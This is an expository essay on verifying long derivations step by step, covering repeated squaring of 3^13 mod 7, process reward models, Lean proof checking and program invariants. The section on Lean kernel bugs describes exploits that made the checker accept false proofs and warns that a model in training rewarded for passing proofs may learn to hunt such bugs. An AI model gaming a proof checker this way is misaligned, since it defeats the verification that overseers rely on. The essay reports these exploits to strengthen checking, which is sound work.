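# Checking the intermediate states of a long derivation: formal proofs, execution traces, commitments and written claims

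## What a judge needs in order to check one state alone

A derivation is a sequence of steps that leads from a starting point to a conclusion. Examples include mathematical proofs, program runs, an AI agent's working log and long arguments in prose. A state is the record of everything that holds at one point of a derivation, and a step is the move from one state to the next. The judge is the person, program or language model that checks a state or a step, usually with less time or skill than the derivation's producer had.

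Checking a derivation by reading it from beginning to end gets harder as the derivation gets longer. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the reader having to hold the whole argument in memory and follow dependencies that reach back many pages. They propose rewriting the proof as self-contained modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof, so that a judge can check each one separately. If the modules are short and not deeply nested, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the proof, while the amount of text the judge reads for each check stays constant.

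That is an attractive bargain, but it depends on three conditions:

1. The state holds everything the next step depends on.
2. Producer and judge fix the rule for a valid step in advance.
3. Correct steps add up to a correct conclusion.

### An example: 3^13 mod 7

Repeated squaring, a standard method for computing large powers, can find 3^13 mod 7, the remainder when 3^13 is divided by 7. It keeps track of a result, a base and an exponent, starting from (1, 3, 13). If the exponent is odd, a step first multiplies the result by the base mod 7. Every step then squares the base mod 7 and halves the exponent, rounding down. When the exponent reaches 0, the result is the answer.

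| State | (result, base, exponent) | How the rule produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3, 13) | starting point |
| 2 | (3, 2, 6) | 13 is odd: 1 × 3 = 3; 3 × 3 = 9, remainder 2 |
| 3 | (3, 4, 3) | 6 is even: result stays at 3; 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 4 | (5, 2, 1) | 3 is odd: 3 × 4 = 12, remainder 5; 4 × 4 = 16, remainder 2 |
| 5 | (3, 4, 0) | 1 is odd: 5 × 2 = 10, remainder 3; 2 × 2 = 4 |

The answer is 3. (The long way round gives 3^13 = 1,594,323, which is 7 × 227,760 + 3.)

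All three conditions hold here, but small changes would break each of them. If the producer leaves out the exponent, a judge who sees (3, 4) followed by (5, 2) cannot tell whether the step is correct, because an odd exponent leads to (5, 2) and an even one to (3, 2). If nobody has settled the order of the two operations, the producer could defend either of two results for the step from state 3. Multiplying before squaring gives (5, 2, 1), while squaring first gives 3 × 2 = 6 and so (6, 2, 1).

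The third condition holds because every valid step leaves result × base^exponent mod 7 unchanged. When the exponent e is even, base^e equals (base²)^(e/2). When e is odd, one factor of the base moves into the result, and the same identity applies to the remaining even power. The quantity starts as 1 × 3^13 and ends as result × base^0, which is the result. So a correct first state and four valid steps guarantee the answer, and a judge can establish this without looking at the computation as a whole.

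### The same conditions in proofs and prose

Three numbers are enough for a power mod 7, but it is less obvious what a proof state must contain. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from proof assistants, the programs in which mathematicians write machine-checkable proofs. A state consists of the assumptions available at that moment and the goal still to prove. If a proof splits into the cases "m is odd" and "m is even", each branch gets its own state with its own extra assumption. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a judge can verify it, so that removing any one makes the step unverifiable.

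But a step may need more than the earlier steps. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, separates three sources a step can draw on: statements from the proof itself, results from the outside literature, and background rules too trivial to mention. Some statements from the proof are available only temporarily, since an assumption made for one case lapses when that case closes. Sun tried the scheme on 21 research-level proofs, ten of them flawed. A language model that read each proof whole caught eight of the ten. The step-by-step agent caught all ten, but it also failed to verify three of the eleven sound proofs. In one of these, a step needed a certain group to be linear, which specialists in the area take for granted but is not stated in the text. The sample is small, but the first condition predicts this failure, because a judge who sees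 only the state cannot accept a step that depends on a premise missing from it.

States can also lose facts that the derivation established. *SymStep* (2026) gives a short logic puzzle in which a model correctly deduces that Adam is the engineer, then lists him as the teacher in its final answer. The earlier deduction was not carried forward to the final step, where it would have contradicted the answer. *SymStep* proposes recording each deduction as an explicit fact about one person and one attribute, and checking every new fact against those already accepted.

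Written steps are also often too coarse to check. A single line may substitute a value, unfold a definition and change the goal. Wang and colleagues point out that if a proof claims to derive b from a and then c from b, proving that a implies c does not validate either step, because a strong prover can get from a to c by another route and miss the flaw. Their system therefore splits each line into smaller transitions. On 350 olympiad-style problems, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, it correctly identified the first faulty step, or judged a sound proof correct, in 81.43% of cases. Without the smaller transitions, accuracy fell to 60.86%, below the 72.29% that the same model reached by reading the proof and giving a verdict directly.

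How firmly the rule can be fixed depends heavily on the material. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses equational proofs, in which each line must follow from the one before by cited identities. A judge must list the rewrites behind every step to accept a proof, or give the first incorrect step and the source of the error to reject it, which leaves little room for dispute. *VeryTrace* (2026) covers both computations and deductions in words. For a computation, a program takes the values from state t, evaluates the expression and compares the result with state t+1. For a deduction, a language model is given the premises and the name of the inference rule and judges whether the claim follows. The rule is therefore named, but applying it depends on the model's judgement.

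Finally, correct steps prove a result only if they fit together. Two lemmas that cite each other can both pass a local check while proving nothing, so Barkallah and colleagues require that the dependencies between modules contain no circle. They also require a module that uses a lemma to show that the lemma's premises hold. Their example is an attempted solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which one result establishes that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, but a later lemma uses it as if all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. A judge who sees both statements together can tell that the second does not follow from the first. *LogicTrack* (2026) prevents circular dependencies by allowing each step to draw only on the problem and on conclusions that have already passed.

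The start and end of the derivation also need checking, because a flawless derivation of the wrong theorem would pass a check of every step. For research-level proofs, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that the theorem proved was the one assigned.

Even a judge that rarely errs will also reject many long, sound derivations if it checks them step by step, because a derivation passes only if every step passes. If the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, independently of the others, a sound derivation of 100 steps passes about 37% of the time.

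### One planted fault and two kinds of check

If the producer makes one mistake, squaring the base before the multiplication at the third step, state 4 becomes (6, 2, 1). The producer then follows the rule correctly. Since 6 × 2 = 12 leaves remainder 5, the final state is (5, 4, 0), which gives the wrong answer, 5.

| State | Faulty run | Does it follow from the state before? | result × base^exponent mod 7 |
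|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3, 13) | starting point | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 6) | yes | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 4, 3) | yes | 3 |
| 4 | (6, 2, 1) | no | 5 |
| 5 | (5, 4, 0) | yes | 5 |

The third column is the step check, which tests whether a state follows from the one before it. It needs only two adjacent states and a couple of multiplications, however long the derivation is. It catches the fault if the judge checks the right pair. The last step passes because (5, 4, 0) does follow from (6, 2, 1). Mukherjee and colleagues call this kind of mistake, a valid step from a false premise, an accumulation error.

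The fourth column is the state check, which tests whether a state is correct given only the original problem, without any neighbouring state. But to see that 5 is the wrong value for state 4, the judge has to compare it with 3^13 mod 7, which takes as much work to calculate as the original problem. A judge who can do that work already has the answer and needs the derivation only to find out where the producer went wrong.

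The two checks can also disagree in the opposite direction. If state 3 is replaced with (3, 1, 3), the step check fails because 2 × 2 is 4, not 1. The state check passes because 3 × 1^3 = 3, and valid steps from there lead through (3, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 0) and the right answer. The invalid step is acceptable to someone who only wants the remainder, but not to someone who wants a proof.

Reasoning in ordinary language has no formula like result × base^exponent, so researchers estimate whether a state is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. A language model completes a partial solution several times, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. If any completion is right, the partial solution counts as correct. This check again requires knowing the answer in advance.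 According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a single training example can take up to 20 million tokens and cost hundreds of dollars. The check can also accept an incorrect state if a capable model recovers from the error, or reject a correct state if a weak model fails to complete the solution.

A model trained to score intermediate states directly can substitute for the exact check and takes less computation. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that one such scorer estimated correctness poorly and became less reliable deeper into a solution, where a judge most needs the help. Later scorers may well be better, but they would still only estimate a value that the exact check computes.

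### Finding the fault without checking every step

A judge who can check only some of the steps might pick them at random. If exactly one of n steps is faulty and the judge checks k of them, the chance of finding the fault is k/n, because each step is equally likely to be picked. In the example, one check out of four succeeds with probability 1/4. With 10,000 steps and 100 checks the chance is 1%, and to reach 95% the judge has to check 95% of the steps. Sampling is much better at catching general sloppiness. If 100 of the 10,000 steps were faulty, the same 100 checks would find at least one of them about 63% of the time. But a dishonest producer needs only one faulty step to turn 3 into 5.

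Halving the interval looks far more efficient. The judge tests the middle state, keeps the half that must contain the fault, and repeats, which takes about 14 tests for 10,000 steps. In the faulty run, state 3 passes and state 4 fails, so the fault lies in the step between them. This works because valid steps carry a wrong value forward unchanged, so every state after a single fault fails. If several faults partly cancel out, halving still ends at a faulty step, though perhaps not the first.

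Each of those tests is a state check. A step check in the middle can't replace it, because knowing that step 5,000 is valid doesn't show which half contains the fault. Luo and colleagues could use halving because they had the answers to their training problems. With r completions at each tested point, their search needs on the order of r log M completions for a solution of M steps, while testing every step would take rM. For their purpose, finding the first faulty step is enough. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the accompanying labelling convention, which counts every step before the first error as correct and every step after it as incorrect. The last step of the faulty run would be labelled "incorrect" even though it passes the step check.

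In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested halving without a real state check. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the logs of failed AI agent systems and asked which half of the log held the decisive mistake. On logs from a hand-built system, when the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task, halving found the exact step in 6.90% of cases. Going through the log step by step found it in 8.77%, and reading everything at once in 3.51%. A random guess would have scored 4.16%. Halving used about 35,000 tokens per log, compared with 88,000 for the step-by-step method.

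GPT-4o is an old model, and these percentages would surely be higher today. But one wrong answer would still send the search into the wrong half, and the search never goes back. A judge that picks the right half 90% of the time, independently at each of the seven stages, finds the right step among 128 in only about 48% of attempts.

The judge can halve without state checks, but this requires a rival derivation. Suppose a second producer publishes the correct run from the first table. The two runs end differently, so the judge compares them in the middle and finds that they agree on state 3 and disagree on state 4. A single step check from (3, 4, 3) then shows that (5, 2, 1) is right and (6, 2, 1) is wrong, without the judge computing 3^13. For n steps, this takes roughly log n comparisons and one step check.

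The rival has to use the same rule and the same format for states, and the rule has to allow only one next state. At least one of the two producers also has to be right, because the comparison would miss an error if both made the same early mistake.

Outside computation, the requirement that each state have a single next state is hard to meet. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) compares an agent's log with an optimal one step by step and labels the first mismatch as the error. This procedure would also find an error in the log of an agent that took a different but workable route.

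If a critic names a suspected error, the judge doesn't have to search for it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits the work between two components. One proposes as many possible errors as it can, and the other rules on each separately. Ruling on a named error is a narrower and easier task than judging a whole solution, but the second component still receives the full problem and solution, so it doesn't check the error in isolation. If the critic finds nothing, the solution may still contain errors that it missed.

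### Four forms of state, and a dissenting view

Producers can try to meet the three conditions in four ways. With machine-checked proofs, the author writes each step in a formal language, and a program accepts or rejects it. An execution trace records the states a program passed through, so a judge can rerun any stretch of the program. With commitments, the producer publishes a short value for each state, usually a hash, before anyone asks about that state, and so cannot change it afterwards. With written claims, the author uses ordinary language and lists each claim's premises beside it.

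Unlike all four, *OPV* (2025) holds that some derivations must be read whole. It instructs its judges to evaluate the entire solution because a step that looks wrong at first, such as one that introduces a false root of an equation, may be corrected later.

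## The case for machine-checked proof steps

Length is not a problem for a machine-checked proof, because a program checks the ten-thousandth step exactly as it checks the first and gives the same result every time it runs. To get these checks, an author writes the derivation in a proof assistant such as Lean. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish proofs in Lean.

### Goals, tactics and the kernel

Lean displays the assumptions and the goal of every state. Lean's reference manual has a small example, a function that returns k if k is odd and k + 1 otherwise. The proof that the result is always odd splits into two cases. When k is not odd, the state is:

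```
k : Nat
h : ¬k % 2 = 1
⊢ (k + 1) % 2 = 1
```

The first line introduces k as a natural number. The second states the assumption, named h, that k does not leave remainder 1 when divided by 2. The goal comes after the ⊢ sign. A judge can assess this state without seeing the rest of the proof, because if k is even then k + 1 is odd.

Authors move from state to state with commands called tactics. A tactic closes the goal, replaces it with new goals that together imply it, or fails with an error. Here, splitting into cases turned one goal into two, and an arithmetic tactic can close the goal shown above.

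Tactics can be long and complicated programs, but nobody has to trust them. Each tactic contributes a piece of a proof term, which is the whole proof written in Lean's core language. Once no goals remain, Lean passes the term to the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book, describes the kernel as a program with only what it needs to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. If a tactic has a bug and produces a bad term, the kernel should reject it.

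In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If a later step gives this function a proof of something other than A, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the term, much as a compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function that takes a number. The kernel also checks that the type of the complete term matches the stated theorem.

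Machine checking catches the gaps that trouble judges of written proofs. In Lean, the misused lemma in Barkallah and colleagues' olympiad example would list its same-sign condition as a hypothesis, and the author would have to prove that condition to apply the lemma. Lean also prevents two lemmas from being used to prove each other, since a lemma can cite only what Lean has already accepted.

Anyone who cites a finished lemma needs only its statement, which lists every hypothesis, gives every variable a type and uses definitions that the reader can look up. Large projects can therefore divide their work by statement. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one such project on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The project had a "blueprint", a map of all the formal statements and how they depend on one another.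 Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could each pick one statement from the map and prove it.

### A valid step and a faulty one in Lean

The rule for computing 3^13 mod 7 by repeated squaring takes two lines of Lean. The lines below it show the valid step from state 3 and the faulty version, in which the producer squared the base too early.

```lean
def step : Nat × Nat × Nat → Nat × Nat × Nat
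  | (r, b, e) => (if e % 2 = 1 then r * b % 7 else r, b * b % 7, e / 2)

example : step (3, 4, 3) = (5, 2, 1) := by decide
example : step (3, 4, 3) = (6, 2, 1) := by decide
```

The letters r, b and e stand for the result, base and exponent. Division of natural numbers rounds down. The keyword `example` states a theorem without naming it. The tactic `decide` works on statements that a computation can settle, and it runs the computation.

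Lean accepts the first example without any message. For the second, it returns an error because `decide` proved the proposition false. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, documents this error for false statements. The definition multiplies r by the old value of b, so the order of multiplying and squaring is unambiguous.

The last step of the faulty run, `step (6, 2, 1) = (5, 4, 0)`, passes here too. But no sequence of accepted steps leads from the starting point to (6, 2, 1), so the author cannot use it to prove that 3^13 leaves remainder 5.

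Four accepted steps don't give the answer by themselves. The author also needs the fact that a step leaves result × base^exponent mod 7 unchanged. In Lean, that is a lemma about all states at once (its proof is omitted here):

```lean
def value : Nat × Nat × Nat → Nat
  | (r, b, e) => r * b ^ e % 7

theorem step_keeps_value (r b e : Nat) :
    value (step (r, b, e)) = value (r, b, e)
```

Once Lean has accepted a proof of this lemma, it covers a run of any length from any starting state.

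The judge learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance. `decide` can determine whether a statement is true or false, but most tactics only search for a proof, and an error means that the search found none. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives an example from a 1960 olympiad problem. One model tried to prove the bound x < 45/8 with a single call to `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, and got an error. Another model succeeded with the same tactic after first proving some intermediate facts. The bound was correct, but the first model had tried to prove it in too large a step.

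### Lean's verdicts as a training signal

Kim and Yun mainly wanted to use these step verdicts to train language models that write Lean proofs. The usual reward depends only on whether the whole proof passes, so a proof with nineteen good tactics and one bad one gets the same reward as a proof with twenty bad ones.

The method splits each attempted proof into tactics, in the order they appear, and looks each one up in Lean's error log. A tactic with no error counts as locally sound. The first tactic with an error counts as faulty, and so does every tactic after it, even if Lean reports no error there, because the model wrote those tactics as the continuation of an invalid beginning.

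A tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the faulty tactic and any after it score −0.1. Kim and Yun take this score and subtract the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeeded. They add the result to the usual whole-proof reward, but only at the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic and so determines how the proof continues. If half of the attempts succeed, the added term is 0.5 for a tactic in a successful proof, −0.55 for a sound tactic in a failed proof and −0.6 for a faulty one, so a sound tactic in a failed proof is penalized almost as much as a faulty one.

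Two models of 7 billion parameters were trained on 10,000 samples, with Lean's check of each attempt limited to 15 seconds. The models were tested on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems. The table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts.

| Model | Test | Before this training | Whole-proof reward only | With tactic scores added |
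|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

These gains are small. The largest, 2.5 points on MiniF2F's 244 test problems, amounts to about six problems, and it's unclear how much of it comes from the step verdicts. In one variant, Kim and Yun gave sound and faulty tactics in a failed proof the same penalty, so training no longer used Lean's verdicts on single steps. STP-Lean still solved 58.7% of MiniF2F, so most of the gain seems to come from something else, perhaps the extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, the same variant fell to 18.1%, which is weak evidence that the verdicts help.

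The models were also far from the best available. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) report that the leading provers of the time scored close to 100% on MiniF2F. It is an open question whether step verdicts would help a model that already writes mostly sound tactics.

Kim and Yun also warn that a tactic can be sound and still contribute nothing to the proof, or even make it impossible to finish. Suppose the goal is to show that 3^13 mod 7 is either 3 or 5. The tactic `right` commits the proof to showing that it is 5. Lean accepts this without error, because a proof that the remainder is 5 would prove that it is 3 or 5. But the remainder is 3, so the new goal cannot be proved.

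Lean performs the step check. A state check would determine whether the current goal can still be proved, and Lean has no general way to do that. Kim and Yun interpret their scores as roughly approximating the probability that a partial proof can be completed, which is what a state check would need.

### What the reader of a released proof still has to check

Until recently, the main objection to formal proof was that it is hard to write. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues gave several models 100 algebra problems at the level of honours or graduate exams. With 64 attempts at each problem, the best models produced valid Lean proofs for three. On 100 harder problems, at the level of PhD qualifying exams and above, no model produced a valid proof.

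This objection is now much weaker. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems, including a construction of a non-sofic group and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when certain algebras determine the groups they come from. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean.

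The manuscript runs to 249 pages. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a commentary on the release by the technology company noze, notes that a file in the repository lists twelve main results. For each result, the file gives the name of the formal statement, its location and the axioms it uses. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so at that point no mathematician had vouched for the proofs. A reader who trusts Lean can read the twelve statements instead of the full manuscript.

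People most need to check those statements and the definitions they use. The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement correctly translates the conjecture. Writing definitions is much of the work at research level. Of Jiang and colleagues' hardest problems, 38% needed definitions missing from Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, at an average of 2.4 per problem. If a release defines "sofic" wrongly, its theorem about non-sofic groups may be easy to prove and of no interest.

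The documentation for *Comparator*, a Lean proof-checking tool, gives an example of how little a valid formal proof can establish. The solver must supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and prove the equivalence. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the solver supplies the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the proof is valid and takes one line. According to the documentation, such challenges always need an additional check, possibly by a person.

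A checked proof also depends on its assumptions. Mathlib normally relies on three standard axioms, but an author can declare others, and a false one would make any theorem provable. An author can also write `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean treat an unproved claim as proved. Lean then accepts the false claim `3 ^ 13 % 7 = 5` with a warning. The placeholder is useful for unfinished work, but one left in an early lemma leaves everything that depends on it unproved. noze found no `sorry` and no extra axioms in the ten main files.

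The Lean Language Reference sets out a series of checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it establishes | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this statement | A placeholder or false axiom in an earlier lemma |
| `#print axioms` | Which axioms the theorem depends on, with placeholders shown as `sorryAx` | Code that adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
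| `lean4checker` | The stored proofs pass when the kernel runs through them again | Stored files that an attacker has corrupted |
| Comparator | The proof passes again, and its statement matches a trusted copy | A wrong statement in the trusted copy, or a bug in the kernel or the sandbox |

The ticks alone are enough for honest work, but not when the author may be trying to fool the reader. The reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the latter category. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits presented a tiny, nonsensical "proof" of the theorem that received the blue ticks in Lean 4.33.1. It exploited a fault in a low-level function for cutting up strings, outside the kernel, which the developers have since patched.

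Comparator protects the reader by separating the statement from the proof. The reader writes the statement in a trusted file or obtains it from someone reliable. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, so that hostile code in it can't touch the reader's files, and exports it in a plain format. Outside the sandbox, Comparator compares the submitted statement and every definition it uses with the trusted version, looks for forbidden axioms and runs the proof through the kernel. It can also check the proof with nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers, people review the problems before publication and Comparator checks the solutions.

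OpenAI's repository includes files for such a re-check. They contain `sorry`, as noze points out, because a challenge file holds the statement with a blank where the proof should go.

### Bugs in the kernel

All of these checks rely on the kernel. In the summer of 2026, several people found ways to make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which any theorem follows.

The first fix came on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits the discovery to Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The exploit worked only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel, and Comparator's users were safe from it.

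The next one was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about number sequences generated by a simple rule. The disproof contained no placeholders. According to the developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel dropped certain unused parameters of a type before checking them, so a badly typed argument there could go undetected. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

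The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that this bug also got past Comparator. A second kernel, nanoda, should have caught it, because nanoda did check the place that the official kernel had missed. But Kumar's file also exploited an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda, so it passed there too. Nanoda's current version had already fixed that bug. Two independent kernels are still much harder to fool than one, provided both are up to date.

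The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes more fixes, released on 21 August. One of the bugs matters for checking a state alone, because it made the result of a single comparison depend on what the kernel had checked earlier. The kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal and chained them together, so if a equals b and b equals c, it took a to equal c. However, its equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions. The kernel could therefore reject a = c when it compared only a and c, but accept it after comparing a with b and b with c. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the problem using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent turned it into two separate exploits. Nanoda rejects both, although it had also accepted a bogus proof based on another bug fixed in the same release.

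So the kernel can have bugs, and AI models are now good at finding them. That is worrying if a model in training is rewarded for every proof that passes, because it may learn to look for such bugs. They matter much less for an honest author, since most of the exploits needed specially constructed input. The certificates OpenAI released on 1 August predate the second round of fixes, so it makes sense to run them again on current versions of both kernels.

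Proofs can be re-checked quickly. In late November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, had 36 entries, including one written in COBOL and another in the typesetting language TeX. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid test proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. It took about 34 minutes of processor time to check the whole of Mathlib, and the fastest checker took about one minute. Some of the entries are variants of one another, and a test suite made up largely of known tricks can't rule out new ones. Proving the checker itself correct is more thorough. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) does this for parts of the kernel, and the work uncovered another soundness bug.

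### Certificates that nobody can read

Some machine-checked derivations satisfy every condition for checking steps but give a reader no ideas to think about. The best-known example is the solution to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. They proved the impossibility with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a large set of yes-or-no constraints, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

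Each step in such a certificate adds a new constraint, and checking it is mechanical. For example, suppose a step claims that 3 and 4 cannot both be red while 12 and 13 are both blue. The checker assumes the opposite and follows the consequences. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the number 5 has to be blue. But 5² + 12² = 13², so 5, 12 and 13 are all blue, which is forbidden, and the claim is therefore correct. A format called LRAT makes checking faster by listing beside each new constraint the earlier ones that the checker needs as premises.

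This step is easy to follow, but the certificate contains an enormous number of others, which combine facts about many numbers at a time and contain no idea that a mathematician could use elsewhere. The lemma `step_keeps_value`, by contrast, explains why repeated squaring works, and the explanation still holds if 3, 13 and 7 are replaced with other numbers.

Writing in Lean doesn't guarantee lemmas of that kind. `3 ^ 13 % 7 = 3` has a one-word proof, `decide`, which computes the answer without explaining it. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic sends a goal to a SAT solver and checks the resulting certificate with compiled code. The kernel accepts the result without repeating the check. Such proofs list `Lean.trustCompiler` among their axioms, and according to the Lean Language Reference, neither `lean4checker` nor Comparator can re-check them.

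A solver certificate may be enough for someone who wants certainty but not understanding. But readable lemmas also help people catch mistakes that the kernel can't detect. A mathematician who doubts the definition of `step` can try `step_keeps_value` on a few small numbers and notice if something is wrong. People can't test a constraint from the middle of a 200-terabyte file this way, so the only part of the solver's proof they can usefully examine is the short program that turned the colouring problem into constraints.

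## The case for program traces that can be run again

Few people prove anything about the code they run, but every program has an exact rule for each of its steps, because the programming language determines what each instruction does. A judge who has the program and a complete record of one state can compute the next state and compare it with the recorded one. This takes no mathematical skill, and it works for ordinary code that nobody designed to be checked.

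Judges can also split the checking across many computers. If a producer saves the state after every million steps of a billion-step run, the trace splits into 1,000 stretches. A thousand computers can each load one saved state, run a million steps and compare the result with the next saved state. They finish in about a thousandth of the original run's time, and if every result matches, the final state follows from the first.

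### Turing's column totals

Alan Turing described this division of labour in June 1949, in a three-page conference paper called "Checking a Large Routine". Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reprints most of it. Turing starts with a sum:

```
  1374
  5906
  6719
  4337
  7768
 -----
 26104
```

Checking this addition in the usual way has to be done in one sitting, because each column depends on the carry from the column to its right. Turing suggests writing down the total of each column separately. From right to left, the totals are 34, 17, 29 and 23. Four people can then check one column each, independently, and a fifth can check that 34 + 170 + 2,900 + 23,000 = 26,104.

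Turing proposed that the programmer write assertions, which are statements about what the machine's memory holds at chosen points in a program. His example computes n! (1 × 2 × … × n) using only addition. One assertion is that a certain memory location holds r!, where r counts the passes through the outer loop. The checker confirms that each assertion leads to the next, given the instructions between them, and can do so "in any order and quite independently". The checker also compares the first and last assertions with what the programmer claims for the whole routine. The checker must also confirm that the routine stops, so the programmer names a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine halts.

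Turing's audience seems to have missed the point. One professor objected to his use of the word "induction". *A large routine* (Wiedijk, 2016) calls the objection clearly absurd from a modern point of view.

Eighteen years later, Floyd (1967) arrived at the same idea in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* and made it systematic. Floyd attaches a proposition to every arrow of a flowchart. For each command, the checker proves that if the proposition on the way in is true, the one on the way out will be too. The programmer needs to write only one proposition at each entrance and one in each innermost loop, and a machine can then fill in the others and attempt the proofs.

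Two years later, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* moved the rules from flowcharts to program text. Hoare writes P {Q} R for "if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes". Separately checked pieces of code can be combined because if one piece takes P to R, and the next takes R to S, then running both in order takes P to S.

### A loop invariant for 3^13 mod 7

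Loops are harder, because three lines of code can produce millions of states and nobody wants to write an assertion for each. Here is repeated squaring as a Python program, which computes 3^13 mod 7 when someone calls `power_mod(3, 13, 7)`:

```python
def power_mod(base, exponent, m):
    result = 1
    while exponent > 0:
        if exponent % 2 == 1:
            result = result * base % m
        base = base * base % m
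        exponent = exponent // 2
    return result
```

Before this loop starts and after every pass, result × base^exponent leaves the same remainder as 3^13 when divided by 7. The Lean lemma `step_keeps_value` was the statement that each pass keeps this true. Programmers call such an assertion a loop invariant.

Hoare's rule for loops requires only that the checker show that if the invariant and the loop's condition are both true before a pass, the invariant is still true after it. Then, when the loop ends, the invariant is true and the condition is false. Here, a false condition means that the exponent has reached 0, and the invariant then guarantees that the result is right.

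An invariant doesn't show that a loop ends. Hoare's example program divides x by y, repeatedly subtracting y and counting the subtractions. He proves that when the program stops, x equals y times the quotient plus the remainder, and the remainder is smaller than y. If y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and never stops. The theorem is still true, because it only concerns runs that finish.

In repeated squaring, the exponent can serve as Turing's decreasing quantity, since it falls from 13 to 6, 3, 1 and 0. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* gives Turing's routine in a form that a modern verification tool can check. It puts the outer loop's invariant, u = r!, next to the decreasing quantity, n − r.

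### A perfect trace of the wrong program

Suppose someone asks what day of the week it will be in 3^13 days if today is Monday. Dividing 3^13 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, so the answer is Thursday. A judge who receives a program for this calculation and its trace can test whether the program ran as the trace shows, whether its assertions hold at each state, and whether it computes what the person asked. A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another.

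Imagine that the programmer swaps two parts of the loop, so that every pass squares the base before the multiplication. The run now goes through these states:

(1, 3, 13), (2, 2, 6), (2, 4, 3), (4, 2, 1), (2, 4, 0)

Running the program again gives the same states and the same answer, 2. A rerun would have caught the error in the faulty run described earlier, where the producer broke the rule once. It can't catch the mistake here, because the program follows its rule but the rule is wrong, so the program has computed 9^13 mod 7. Checking the invariant reveals the mistake at the second state, because 2 × 2^6 = 128, which leaves remainder 2 instead of 3. A weaker assertion, such as "the result is between 0 and 6", would miss the mistake because it holds at all five states.

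Suppose the loop is right, but the last line of the program converts the result 3 to the third day of the week, Wednesday, when the correct answer is Thursday. The rerun still matches the trace and the invariant still holds at every step, so neither check catches the error.

| Program | Same states when run again? | Invariant holds throughout? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct loop, counts three days on from Monday | yes | yes | Thursday (right) |
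| Squares too early, counts two days on from Monday | yes | no | Wednesday (wrong) |
| Correct loop, takes the third day of the week | yes | yes | Wednesday (wrong) |

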